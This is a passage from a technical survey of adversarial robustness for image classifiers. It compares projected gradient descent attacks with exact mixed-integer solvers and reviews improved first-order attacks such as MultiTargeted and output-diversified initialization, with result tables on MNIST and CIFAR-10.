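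Deng and colleagues also show that once ε falls below a further threshold, the loss has only one local maximum within the perturbation ball. That maximum is therefore global, and PGD reaches it with high probability. Researchers usually scale ε with the size of the input, so smaller inputs have smaller balls, with maxima closer together. In simulations with two-dimensional inputs of size 0.01, there was a single maximum even when perturbations could be ten times as large as the input, while larger inputs had many maxima.

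The number of peaks in the two-pixel loss from the first section, 10δ₁δ₂ + 0.2(δ₁ + δ₂), depends on the perturbation limit ε. The product term creates the second peak, but it shrinks in proportion to ε², while the linear term shrinks only in proportion to ε. On a disc of radius ε around the image, the second peak disappears once ε is below 0.014.

These theorems apply only to the weights a network has before training. Training drives the prediction error towards zero, which violates the assumption that the error stays away from zero and shrinks the gradient of the squared loss. Deng and colleagues therefore expect slower convergence, which is consistent with the trouble PGD had on their MNIST network after many passes of adversarial training. Unless ε is below the second threshold, the theorem guarantees a local maximum but not how high it is.

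Other results on random networks are weaker, because they show that gradient steps find some adversarial example but not necessarily the worst one. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one step along the gradient flips the sign of the output, with a perturbation about 1/√*d* times the length of an input with *d* dimensions. For an image with 784 pixels, that is under 4%. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends the result to random convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. With high probability, the output of such a network is at most some constant *a*, and the gradient has length at least *C* and changes by at most *C*/3 within a radius of 2*a*/*C*. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers the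 output by at least (2*a*/*C*)(2*C*/3) = 4*a*/3, which is enough to flip its sign. Neither paper shows whether PGD finds the worst perturbation, which is what matters on a network that resists most perturbations.

### Guarantees for networks with other weights

Theories of adversarial training often don't address the inner problem. For example, *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) guarantees a small loss only against the attack used in training. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, analyze the inner problem directly for two-class networks with one hidden layer of any width and any hidden-layer weights. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a slope α instead of setting them to zero. Mianjy and Arora also change the attacker's objective, so that PGD increases the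 logarithm of the wrong class's probability.

If an allowed perturbation gives the wrong class a probability of *p* and fools the network by a large enough margin, PGD finds a perturbation that gives the wrong class a probability of at least *p*/2, minus a term that shrinks as the number of steps grows. Since *p* can't exceed 1, the guaranteed probability never exceeds one half, so the theorem never guarantees a wrong prediction.

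The theorem also requires a large margin. The size of the weights limits how far the output can move between the image and the edge of the ball to some distance *D*, and the margin must be at least 2(1 − α)*D*. For slopes α below one half, this is more than *D*, so the network must already misclassify the unperturbed image. The theorem is therefore informative about attacks only for slopes between one half and 1, and at 1 the network is linear.

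Another approach is to bound the loss's curvature, meaning how fast its gradient changes. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) replaced the fixed limit on the perturbation with a penalty of γ/2 times its squared length. If γ exceeds the largest curvature of the loss, the penalized loss has only one peak, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. But the resulting perturbation is small. At the peak, the loss's gradient equals γ times the perturbation, so the perturbation's length is the gradient's length divided by γ, which is less than the gradient's length divided by the largest curvature. The paper accordingly claims only small to moderate robustness.

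The same ratio appears in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which treats the L2 problem as a repeated update. Each step rescales the gradient at the current perturbation to length ε and uses the result as the next perturbation. The updates converge when 2ε times the curvature is less than the length of the gradient at the original image. For the two-pixel loss, the curvature is 10 and the gradient's length is 0.283, so the condition is ε < 0.014, the same radius at which the second peak disappears.

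Such conditions need a smooth loss, so they don't apply directly to a ReLU network, whose gradient changes suddenly at the edges of its linear pieces.

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) gives a condition, checkable image by image, that proves a perturbation is the worst one for a network with smooth activations. Let *f* be the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. The attacker wants to minimize *f* within an L2 ball of radius ρ. Singla and Feizi add a term (η/2)(‖δ‖² − ρ²) to *f*, with η large enough to cancel any downward curvature, so that the sum has a single minimum that is easy to find. If this minimum lies on the edge of the ball, it is the true worst case, because the added term is zero there and never positive inside the ball, so no point inside can have a lower *f*.

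Singla and Feizi also used this approach for the related problem of finding the nearest point on the decision boundary. On networks trained on MNIST, the condition held and the point found was provably the nearest in 44.17% of cases with two layers, 22.59% with three and 19.53% with four. When the condition fails, the method gives only a bound.

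## Exact solvers and the errors PGD missed

For a small enough network, a solver can find the worst perturbation of an image and prove that it is the worst. The hardness results in the previous section mean that the solver may need exponential time on some networks, but it finishes within seconds on many small trained ones. Several groups have used such solvers to count the adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.

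### Turning a network into linear constraints

Between its ReLUs, a network computes only weighted sums, which are linear equations. The ReLU itself, *y* = max(0, *x*), is not linear, but four linear inequalities and a switch *a* describe it exactly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, by Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake, uses the following form, where *l* and *u* are known limits on the ReLU's input, so that *l* ≤ *x* ≤ *u*:

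$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

When *a* is 0, *y* ≥ 0 and *y* ≤ *ua* force *y* to be 0, and *y* ≥ *x* then allows only inputs that are zero or negative. When *a* is 1, *y* ≥ *x* and *y* ≤ *x* force *y* to equal *x*, and *y* ≥ 0 then allows only inputs that are zero or positive. The switch therefore records whether the ReLU is on. A problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer linear program, and commercial solvers exist for it.

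The attacker's limits are linear too. Each pixel must stay within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1, and some wrong class must score higher than the correct one. The solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds them, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example, which anyone can check by running the network. If it proves no such values exist, the image is robust to every attack, gradient-based or not. An image stays undecided only if the solver runs out of time.

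Trying every setting of the switches would take far too long, so solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that can be solved quickly. The relaxed network can do everything the real one can and more, so if no perturbation fools the relaxed network, none fools the real one. If a perturbation fools only the relaxed network, the solver picks a switch, makes one copy of the problem with the switch at 0 and another with it at 1, and repeats the procedure on each copy. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls such a perturbation a false alarm and describes each split as refining the approximation, because the chosen ReLU is linear in both copies.

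Gradient ascent almost never finds the peak of the three-pixel loss from the previous section, 10·max(0, min(δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) − 0.09), but an exact solver finds it with its first linear program. Two ReLUs compute *z*₁ = max(0, δ₁ − δ₂) and *z*₂ = max(0, δ₁ − *z*₁ − δ₃), so the smallest of the three changes is δ₁ − *z*₁ − *z*₂. Since *z*₁ and *z*₂ can't be negative and δ₁ is at most 0.1, the loss is at most 0.1, even in the relaxed program. To reach 0.1, the program must set δ₁ to 0.1 and both *z*₁ and *z*₂ to 0, which forces the other two pixels up to 0.1 as well. The program therefore finds the worst corner and proves that it is the worst, without splitting on any switch. The flat region that stops PGD has no effect because the linear program uses constraints on the whole cube and doesn't follow a local slope.

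The solver's speed depends heavily on the limits *l* and *u*. If *l* is at least 0, the ReLU is on for every allowed perturbation, and if *u* is at most 0, it is always off. Such a ReLU is stable and needs no switch, so the program has one binary variable for each unstable ReLU. The method that needs the least computation to get limits is interval arithmetic, which combines the extreme values of a ReLU's inputs as if they varied independently. In the three-pixel example, δ₁ − *z*₁ always lies between −0.1 and 0.1, since it equals the smaller of the first two changes. Interval arithmetic puts the lower limit at −0.3 by combining δ₁ = −0.1 with *z*₁ = 0.2, although these two values can't occur together. A linear program over the relaxed constraints gives a tighter limit of −0.2 but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with intervals and run linear programs only where a tighter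 limit might remove a switch.

Giving switches only to possibly unstable ReLUs saves the solver a great deal of time. In one MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, only about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs on average were possibly unstable within 0.1 of a test image, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced the separate limits with one symmetric limit, so that every ReLU needed a switch, the time rose to 4,598 seconds. A network with the same architecture but trained against PGD had 546 possibly unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image.

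### How close a gradient attack came to the minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used an exact solver to test an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network choose a particular wrong class, rather than the highest loss in a fixed perturbation set. It runs gradient descent on the perturbation's size plus a penalty that vanishes once the attack succeeds. The solver was Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues had built for the collision-avoidance networks of the previous section. Reluplex can decide whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance, so a binary search over distances finds the minimum, here to within 0.001.

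The exact search took so much computation that the network had to be tiny, with three layers of 24 hidden units. It classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues picked 10 digits arbitrarily and attacked each one towards all nine wrong classes, which made 90 cases, on both an ordinary network and a copy trained against PGD. Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the PGD-trained one, with the perturbation measured by its largest pixel change.

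In these finished cases, the attack came within about 12% of the true minimum on average on both networks. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for the hypothesis that first-order attacks are universal and as justification for using them in adversarial training, at least on the data they considered.

Many misses were much larger than the average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the distance the attack found, even on this very small network. The misses also came in clusters. For one image of a nine, the exact solutions on the trained network were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's, depending on the target class. Carlini and colleagues traced the most extreme cases to gradient descent that initially moved away from the best solution and then settled in a worse local minimum.

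They also tried to repair the attack. When they first took a small step from the original image towards the known best solution, gradient descent converged to it. When they first took a random step, the result hardly improved. So the better solution had a basin of attraction that extended close to the original image, but random starting points rarely fell into it. Restart experiments can't detect this situation, which occurred here with fewer than 100 hidden units.

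These misses change the result of a robustness test only when ε lies between the true minimum perturbation and the smallest one the attack finds. Suppose the attack finds nothing smaller than 0.45 for an image whose true minimum is 0.27, which is 40% less. A test at ε = 0.3 then wrongly counts the image as robust, while tests at 0.2 or 0.5 give the right result. An average error of 12% can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on how many images have a true minimum just below ε.

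The same experiment provides the best early evidence that training against PGD works. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, training raised the average minimum distance by a factor of 4.2, from 0.039 to 0.165. Because these are proved minima, the gain holds against any attack. The attack's average shortfall was about 12% on the ordinary network and 11% on the trained one, so training had moved the adversarial examples further away and had not merely hidden them from gradient descent. In 7 of the 35 cases, though, the nearest adversarial example was closer after training, by 12.8% on average. And 35 cases from at most ten digits are weak evidence about larger networks, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge.

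### Counting the images that PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with an exact solver on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. For the networks in the table below, the solver reached a definite answer for every digit, so the exact error is the true share of digits that are misclassified somewhere in the perturbation set. The first four networks have the 4,804-ReLU architecture and were trained to minimize a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed from linear programs. The last network has 400 ReLUs and was trained with PGD.

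The final column, calculated from the other figures, is PGD's failure rate on the digits that the network classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under some allowed perturbation.

| Training | ε | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Attack-caused errors that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable bound | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Provable bound | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
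| Provable bound | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Provable bound | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.68% | 11% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD lowered the network's accuracy by 13.09 percentage points and missed adversarial examples that would have lowered it by another 9.76. PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was therefore 60.8%, while the true figure was 51.0%. At ε = 0.1, the estimate was off by about a quarter of a point. The solver also found an adversarial example for every digit that PGD had flipped.

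PGD still came closer to the exact error than the earlier certificate did in every row of the table. Before exact solvers could handle these networks, the only other evidence was a certificate, which gives a provable but pessimistic upper bound on the error. For the ε = 0.4 network, PGD had established an error of at least 39.22%, the certificate's upper bound was 62.49%, and the exact error was 48.98%.

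PGD tends to miss digits that are only just vulnerable, as the section on restarts described. The same analysis compared networks trained for different perturbation limits (ε). For digits with equally distant adversarial examples, PGD succeeded more often on the network trained for the smaller ε, provided those examples were well inside the limit. A larger ε gives the attack a larger cube to search, and apparently also a loss landscape that guides it less well.

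Tjeng and colleagues don't state how many steps or restarts they used for the PGD figures in their table, which limits what we can conclude about PGD at full strength. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives a better specified comparison, using PGD with 200 steps and 10 random starts and the same mixed-integer formulation as Tjeng and colleagues. Sven Gowal and Jonathan Uesato, who both worked on the paper, later ran 1,800 restarts on the MNIST challenge network. The 2018 paper tested networks with two kinds of provable training, one using bounds from linear programs, as in the table above, and the other using interval arithmetic, which is looser but takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

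They gave the solver ten minutes per digit, tried a simpler relaxation if it ran out of time, and counted the digit as vulnerable if that failed too. The verified error is therefore an upper bound on the true error, and the last column gives the largest share that PGD could have missed.

| Training | ε | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | Verified error | Attack-caused errors missed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
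| Linear-program bounds | 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% | 6% |
| Linear-program bounds | 0.2 | 3.22% | 6.93% | 7.27% | 8% |
| Linear-program bounds | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% | 6% |
| Interval bounds | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 10% |
| Interval bounds | 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% | 21% |
| Interval bounds | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 30% |
| Interval bounds | 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% | 34% |

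For training with linear-program bounds at ε = 0.3, the share of errors that PGD missed was 21% in the earlier table and is at most 6% here. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large part of the earlier gap came from a weak PGD run and would have closed with more steps and starts. More steps and starts wouldn't help much on the networks trained with interval bounds. With the same 200 steps and 10 starts, the gap on those networks grows with ε until PGD may have missed a third of the attack-caused errors, though some of that third could be digits on which the solver timed out.

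### An eight that PGD could not turn into a two

Gowal and colleagues examined one PGD miss in detail, on the 1,365th image in the MNIST test set, which is an eight. They attacked it with ε = 0.1 on a medium-sized network trained with interval bounds. PGD ran for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still predicted an eight under the worst perturbation PGD found. The exact solver found a perturbation within the same limit that changed the prediction to a two.

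They then plotted the loss on the plane through the original image and the two perturbations. The misclassified region occupied only a corner of the allowed area. PGD with a fixed step size can bounce back and forth between the edges of the perturbation set without settling in such a corner. For example, suppose the loss peaks when a single pixel changes by 0.07 and falls off evenly on both sides. Starting from 0, steps of 0.04 bring the change to 0.04, then 0.08, then back to 0.04, and so on, never closer to the peak than 0.01. Halving the step after each overshoot brings the change from 0.08 to 0.06 and then to 0.07.

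Smaller steps wouldn't have solved the other problem that Gowal and colleagues saw in the plot. Over a large part of the perturbation set, the gradient pointed towards the place where PGD ended up and away from the corner with the two. A run that starts in that part follows the gradient correctly and still ends at the wrong peak. They say that PGD failures often combine these two effects. Only the second is an objection to gradients themselves, since any first-order attacker can choose better step sizes.

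### Seven attacks instead of one

Marro and Lombardi's comparison of attacks with an exact solver looks much more favourable to gradient methods. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the best of seven attacks overestimated the smallest fooling perturbation by only 2% to 5% on average. The overestimate was also regular enough that a regression predicting the exact distance from the attacks' distance reached an average R² above 0.99, where 1 would mean a perfect fit. A defender could therefore estimate the true distance quite well by running the attacks and applying a small correction. Marro and Lombardi propose doing this to judge an input's robustness when the network classifies it. They also released the exact and approximate examples as a benchmark called UG100.

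These small errors are compatible with the large misses in the first table. Marro and Lombardi took the best result of seven attacks, so one attack could succeed where another failed. An error in distance also matters only for images whose true minimum distance is just below ε. With ε at 0.3 and an overestimate of 4.65%, these are the images with a minimum between about 0.287 and 0.3. Finally, an R² of 0.99 describes only the typical image and doesn't guarantee a small error on a particular one.

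### Searching over on-off patterns

An exact solver searches over patterns of ReLUs that are on or off, rather than moving through the space of images as a gradient attack does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues turned this search into an attack, BaB-Attack, in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022). They used it on hard cases, where every existing attack had failed but an adversarial example might still exist.

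General mixed-integer solvers could in principle do the same, but they work only on small networks and easy cases. Zhang and colleagues' BaB-Attack still splits on ReLUs, but it replaces the general solver's linear programs with bounds that a GPU can compute quickly, layer by layer. It found adversarial examples where attacks in image space had failed, and it was more successful and more efficient than attacks based on off-the-shelf solvers.

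BaB-Attack uses the network's weights to compute bounds over whole regions of the cube, so it isn't a first-order attack in the sense of the 2017 conjecture, and its successes don't refute that conjecture. They are relevant to the caveat Mądry and colleagues attached to it, that isolated maxima with much larger loss might exist where gradient ascent doesn't reach them. Such points do exist for some images, and any attacker who computes gradients has the weights and can search for them without relying on gradient ascent.

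Researchers who build verifiers now combine the two methods. Zhang and colleagues integrated BaB-Attack into α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), a paper on provable training, counted an image as empirically robust only if both a 40-step PGD attack and the verifier's own search for counterexamples failed. That search tests the images on which the relaxed network does worst, and also runs a gradient attack many times with random step sizes and momentum. The single PGD run is a quick first filter, the role Tjeng and colleagues recommended for heuristic attacks.

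### Which networks solvers can settle

Tjeng and colleagues' network had 4,804 ReLUs, while the largest MNIST classifier in earlier comparable exact studies had 200 units. Gowal and colleagues ran a complete solver on networks with up to 230,000 hidden units. It was too slow for a network with 1.8 million hidden units, trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, so they used interval bounds alone. At ε = 1/255, that network had an error of 90.88% under PGD and a verified error of 93.87%. The gap is small, but the network misclassified 84% of the photographs before any attack.

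How well exact solvers work depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on network size. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that splitting works well on smaller networks with few unstable units because each split simplifies the problem substantially. Each split achieves less on larger networks, or on networks not trained to be easy to certify, and loose bounds add to the difficulty.

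Newer verifiers still use the same basic search, branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for PL-NN Verification* (2019) showed that several earlier exact methods were special cases of it, and considered splitting the set of inputs as well as the ReLUs. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) described it as the state of the art, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) says that tools such as α,β-CROWN are built on it. Much of the recent work concerns which ReLU to split on next, which largely determines how long the search takes.

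Exact solvers can therefore measure what PGD missed best on networks trained to be easy to verify, and worst on the networks for which the 2017 claim matters most. Gowal and colleagues could not verify anything useful about their PGD-trained MNIST networks within the time limit. On Tjeng and colleagues' 4,804-ReLU network, trained against PGD with ε = 0.1, PGD reached an error of 4.10% and the solver found adversarial examples for 4.21% of digits, but it left 300 digits undecided after 20 minutes each. PGD missed 11 of 325 attack-caused errors (about 3%) if all 300 are robust, and 311 of 625 (about half) if all 300 are vulnerable.

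The 400-ReLU network in the first table is the best-resolved case of PGD training, and PGD missed 11% there. That network was trained for ε = 0.15 but tested at 0.1, so many of its adversarial examples may have required perturbations larger than 0.1. A test at 0.15 would probably have been harder for PGD.

Designers can make a network easier to check. Tjeng and colleagues took a 500-ReLU network on which their solver timed out for 16.45% of the digits. They set the smallest weights to zero, 80% of them in the first layer and 25% in the second, and rescaled the rest. The error without an attack rose from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the share of timeouts fell to 3.23%. The true error under attack was between 14.36% and 30.81% for the original network and between 15.03% and 18.26% for the pruned one. PGD had found errors on 11.51% of the digits in the original network, so it had missed at least 285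 vulnerable digits.

On CIFAR-10, verified error remains several points above PGD error even after provable training. With ε at 2 brightness levels, Gowal and colleagues' network trained with interval bounds had an error of 45.09% under PGD and a verified error of 49.98%. At 8 levels, the figures were 65.23% and 67.96%. The 8-level network misclassified half of the unperturbed photographs, compared with 12.7% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

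### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

A solver's certificate applies to the network as a function of real numbers. A deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, often with 24 significant binary digits and with rounding after each operation. A certificate that is correct for the function can therefore be wrong for the program.

Rounding can invalidate a verifier's proof. Suppose the input of a ReLU is the sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which is exactly 1, and the network predicts a three when this ReLU outputs 1 and an eight when it outputs 0. A verifier that uses exact real arithmetic will prove that the prediction is a three for every perturbation of every image. But 16,777,217 needs 25 binary digits, so a computer that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point rounds it to 16,777,216 and gets 0. The deployed program may therefore always predict an eight. A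 computer that adds the two large numbers first gets 1. The order of the additions depends on the software and the hardware, so the same weights can behave differently on two machines.

Ordinary training wouldn't produce such weights, but someone who supplies a network could plant them. In a normal network, rounding changes the scores very slightly and flips a prediction only where two classes are almost tied. A solver's certificate is therefore least reliable when the margin is tiny.

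The solver also introduces numerical error because it has to accept values that are nearly whole numbers. If it treats a switch value of *a* = 0.00001 as off and the upper limit *u* is 100, the constraint *y* ≤ *ua* lets a ReLU that should output 0 output 0.001 instead. Tjeng and colleagues give numerical problems caused by the wide range of a network's coefficients as one reason to remove tiny weights.

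Despite rounding, anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the deployed network on it, so the vulnerable images that PGD missed remain a sound count of its failures once checked this way. There is no comparable check for images the solver has certified, because each run of the network tests only one perturbation.

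## Better starting points and many target classes

In the previous section, an exact solver found a perturbation that got an eight classified as a two after ten PGD runs had failed. PGD failed partly because gradients over much of the cube pointed towards a different peak. An attacker can respond to such failures by changing the loss that the gradient steps climb or the point where they start. These attacks are still first-order, so any large gain over PGD is evidence against the 2017 conjecture.

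### One loss, one wrong class

The attacker wants a wrong prediction, but a prediction is either right or wrong, so this goal gives PGD no useful gradient. PGD therefore maximizes a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, which is usually cross-entropy. Another choice is the margin loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Both losses combine all the wrong classes into one number. The wrong class with the highest logit tends to dominate that number, even if no allowed perturbation can make the network predict it.

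Take an image with 784 pixels, an ε of 0.1 and three classes, A, B and C, of which A is correct. Let *m* be the average change over all the pixels, and let the logits be

$$z_A=0,\qquad z_B=-1+8m,\qquad z_C=-3-32m.$$

Since *m* lies between −0.1 and 0.1, B's logit never gets above −0.2, and no allowed perturbation gets the image classified as B. C's logit reaches +0.2 when every pixel goes down by 0.1, so the image is vulnerable. But at the original image, C's logit is −3, while B's is −1.

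The cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of 1 + e^(−1+8*m*) + e^(−3−32*m*), which rises with *m* whenever *m* is above about −0.015. If PGD starts above that value, it raises every pixel and ends at *m* = 0.1, where A still has a probability of 55%. A random start changes each pixel independently, so the changes mostly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of only 0.002. A start with *m* below −0.015 would be more than seven standard deviations from the mean, so a million restarts would almost certainly all move towards B. The margin loss has the same problem, since it rises with *m* from any start above −0.05.

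Gowal and colleagues, in the 2019 paper whose restart results appeared earlier, avoid this with an attack they call MultiTargeted. Each restart *r* gets its own wrong class *t*ᵣ, and PGD climbs the difference between that class's logit and the correct one's:

$$\hat L^{(r)} = z_{t_r} - z_y .$$

The restarts cycle through all the wrong classes as targets. In the example, the restart that targets C lowers every pixel and reaches the correct corner from any starting point in at most five steps of 0.04.

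| Loss that PGD climbs | Average pixel change at the end | B minus A | C minus A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 0 | −1 | −3 | A |
| Cross-entropy or margin | +0.1 | −0.2 | −6.2 | A |
| B minus A | +0.1 | −0.2 | −6.2 | A |
| C minus A | −0.1 | −1.8 | +0.2 | C |

### When aiming at every class finds the optimum

MultiTargeted can't fail in this example because the logits are linear. Gowal and colleagues prove that one restart per wrong class is enough to find the best attack whenever the network is linear over a convex perturbation set. With linear logits, cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex, so they can have several peaks at the edge of the set, and the starting point determines which one PGD reaches. The difference between a wrong class's logit and the true class's logit is linear, so every local maximum is global. A perturbation fools the network only if one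 of these differences is positive, so maximizing each in turn finds such a perturbation if one exists.

They also measured how often plain PGD fails in this setting by drawing a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes and giving PGD two restarts. It fooled 96.16% of the classifiers that some perturbation could fool. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when one was. In simulations with more classes, plain PGD also failed more often when fewer wrong classes were reachable. This is a problem for robustness testing because robust classifiers leave few wrong classes within reach.

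Real networks are not linear, so the theorem does not apply to them. Gowal and colleagues construct small examples in which a non-convex set favours MultiTargeted and others in which it favours plain PGD. Dividing restarts among classes can also weaken the attack. Suppose PGD already moves toward the best target class for some image, but only one start in 100 succeeds. With 180 plain restarts, the attack has an 84% chance of breaking the image. If MultiTargeted divides the same 180 restarts among nine incorrect classes, only 20 aim at the best one, and the chance drops to 18%. MultiTargeted should therefore do better than plain PGD when PGD moves toward a poor target class, and worse when good starts are rare.

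Both happened on the networks that Mądry's group released as public challenges. The table gives accuracy under attacks of 1,000 steps per run. The plain and MultiTargeted attacks used the same number of gradient steps. The third network was trained with a different method, TRADES.

| Attack | MNIST challenge | CIFAR-10 challenge | CIFAR-10, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned plain PGD | 88.21% | 44.51% | 53.70% |
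| MultiTargeted | 88.43% | 44.05% | 53.07% |
| Both combined | 88.36% | 44.03% | 53.07% |
| Best of the three on each image | 88.18% | 44.03% | 53.05% |

The paper's abstract reports 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10 for MultiTargeted, but these figures come from the combined attack, which adds restarts on the margin loss and uses about 11% more gradient steps. The distinction matters on MNIST, because tuned plain PGD beat both versions, but hardly matters on CIFAR-10.

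Gowal and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to a network that is far from linear around the test digits, so the number of restarts matters more than the choice of loss. A smaller experiment supports this. With 180 runs each, plain PGD reduced the MNIST challenge network's accuracy to 88.49% and MultiTargeted reduced it to 88.89%. MultiTargeted caught up, reaching 88.45%, only with 180 runs per class, which took nine times the compute. On a much smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly, MultiTargeted was the stronger attack with equal compute, reducing accuracy to 73.56%, compared with 74.13% for plain PGD.

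An attack often doesn't need to target every class. On three of four robust CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted beat plain PGD with the same amount of computation even when it targeted only the two wrong classes with the highest logits. The same was true of three ImageNet networks, tested at ε = 16/255. Among these, a network with added denoising layers seemed more robust than the standard version under plain PGD, but the two did equally well under MultiTargeted. Later attacks also use multiple targets, such as GAMA-MT, a variant of GAMA.

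### Starts that differ in their outputs

The three-class example also shows why random starts add so little variety. C's logit can range from −6.2 to +0.2 within the cube, but uniform noise typically moves it by less than 0.1 because the pixel changes mostly cancel. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured this effect on a robust CIFAR-10 network. They drew ten uniform starts around each of 100 images and found an average distance of 0.38 between the resulting logit vectors. Two ordinary PGD steps from each start increased it only to 0.43.

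Their alternative, output-diversified initialization (ODI), first moves each start in a random direction in the space of outputs. For each restart, the attacker draws a random vector *w* with one number between −1 and 1 for every class, and then takes two steps up the gradient of the weighted sum of logits *w*·*f*(*x*):

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x_k+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,(w\cdot f(x_k))\big)\Big).$$

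The step size η is usually the full ε. PGD then starts from the resulting point and uses its normal loss. The average distance between logit vectors rose to 6.41.

In the three-class example, the weighted sum changes with *m* at a rate of 8*w*_B − 32*w*_C. This rate is negative for half of all random vectors, and the two ODI steps then move every pixel to −0.1. Cross-entropy keeps the pixels there, and the attack succeeds. Five ODI restarts would therefore find C 97% of the time, while a million uniform restarts would almost certainly miss it.

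Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start using the same total number of steps, so each PGD run after ODI was two steps shorter. With 20 restarts, ODI lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on the CIFAR-10 challenge network, from 43.5% to 42.3% on a robust ImageNet network, and from 90.31% to 90.21% on the MNIST challenge network. They suggest that ODI helps more on networks with more non-linear layers, because such layers weaken the link between variety in pixels and variety in outputs. But the three-class example has no non-linear layers, and uniform noise still gives almost no variety in its outputs, so the number of pixels alone can cause this.

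The CIFAR-10 gain partly reflects a weak baseline. Tashiro and colleagues ran PGD on the margin loss, but Mądry and colleagues had already found that PGD on a loss of this kind was about a point less effective against their CIFAR-10 network than PGD on cross-entropy. The public leaderboard lists 45.21% accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy with ten restarts and half as many steps. ODI improves on that figure by about 0.8 points, compared with 1.6 points over the margin-loss baseline.

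The following table lists results on the CIFAR-10 challenge network by compute. The single-start figures come from *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019), a study of random step sizes. The step counts are upper limits, since an attack can stop as soon as it succeeds.

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start of 20 steps | 20 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 1 start of 100 steps | 100 | 45.29% |
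| PGD, 10 starts of 20 steps | 200 | 45.21% |
| PGD on the margin loss, 20 starts of 20 steps | 400 | 46.06% |
| ODI, 20 starts of 20 steps | 400 | 44.45% |
| Starts aimed at one wrong class each, 20 of 20 steps | 400 | 44.33% |
| Tuned ODI, 20 starts of 150 steps | 3,000 | 44.00% |
| Tuned plain PGD, 180 starts of 1,000 steps | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted, 20 starts of 1,000 steps per class | 180,000 | 44.05% |

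With 400 steps, ODI did slightly better than tuned plain PGD with 180,000. On MNIST, tuned ODI with a million steps per digit lowered accuracy to 88.13%, fooling the model on only eight more digits out of 10,000 than tuned plain PGD with 1.8 million steps.

For the sixth row, Tashiro and colleagues used MultiTargeted's logit difference for the two initial steps. This is ODI with *w* set to +1 for the target class, −1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. It did slightly better than a random *w* on all three networks. They think this is because the initial steps already work as an attack.

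The table is fairly reassuring about the 2017 claim. On a network trained against PGD, far better first-order attacks lowered accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points more than ten ordinary restarts did. The gap can be much larger on other defences. Tashiro and colleagues tested six published defences on CIFAR-10. Twenty uniform restarts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points compared with a single start, and ODI lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points. The 17-point drop, from 56.49% to 39.52%, moved one defence from third place to last.

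### Learning from the starts that worked

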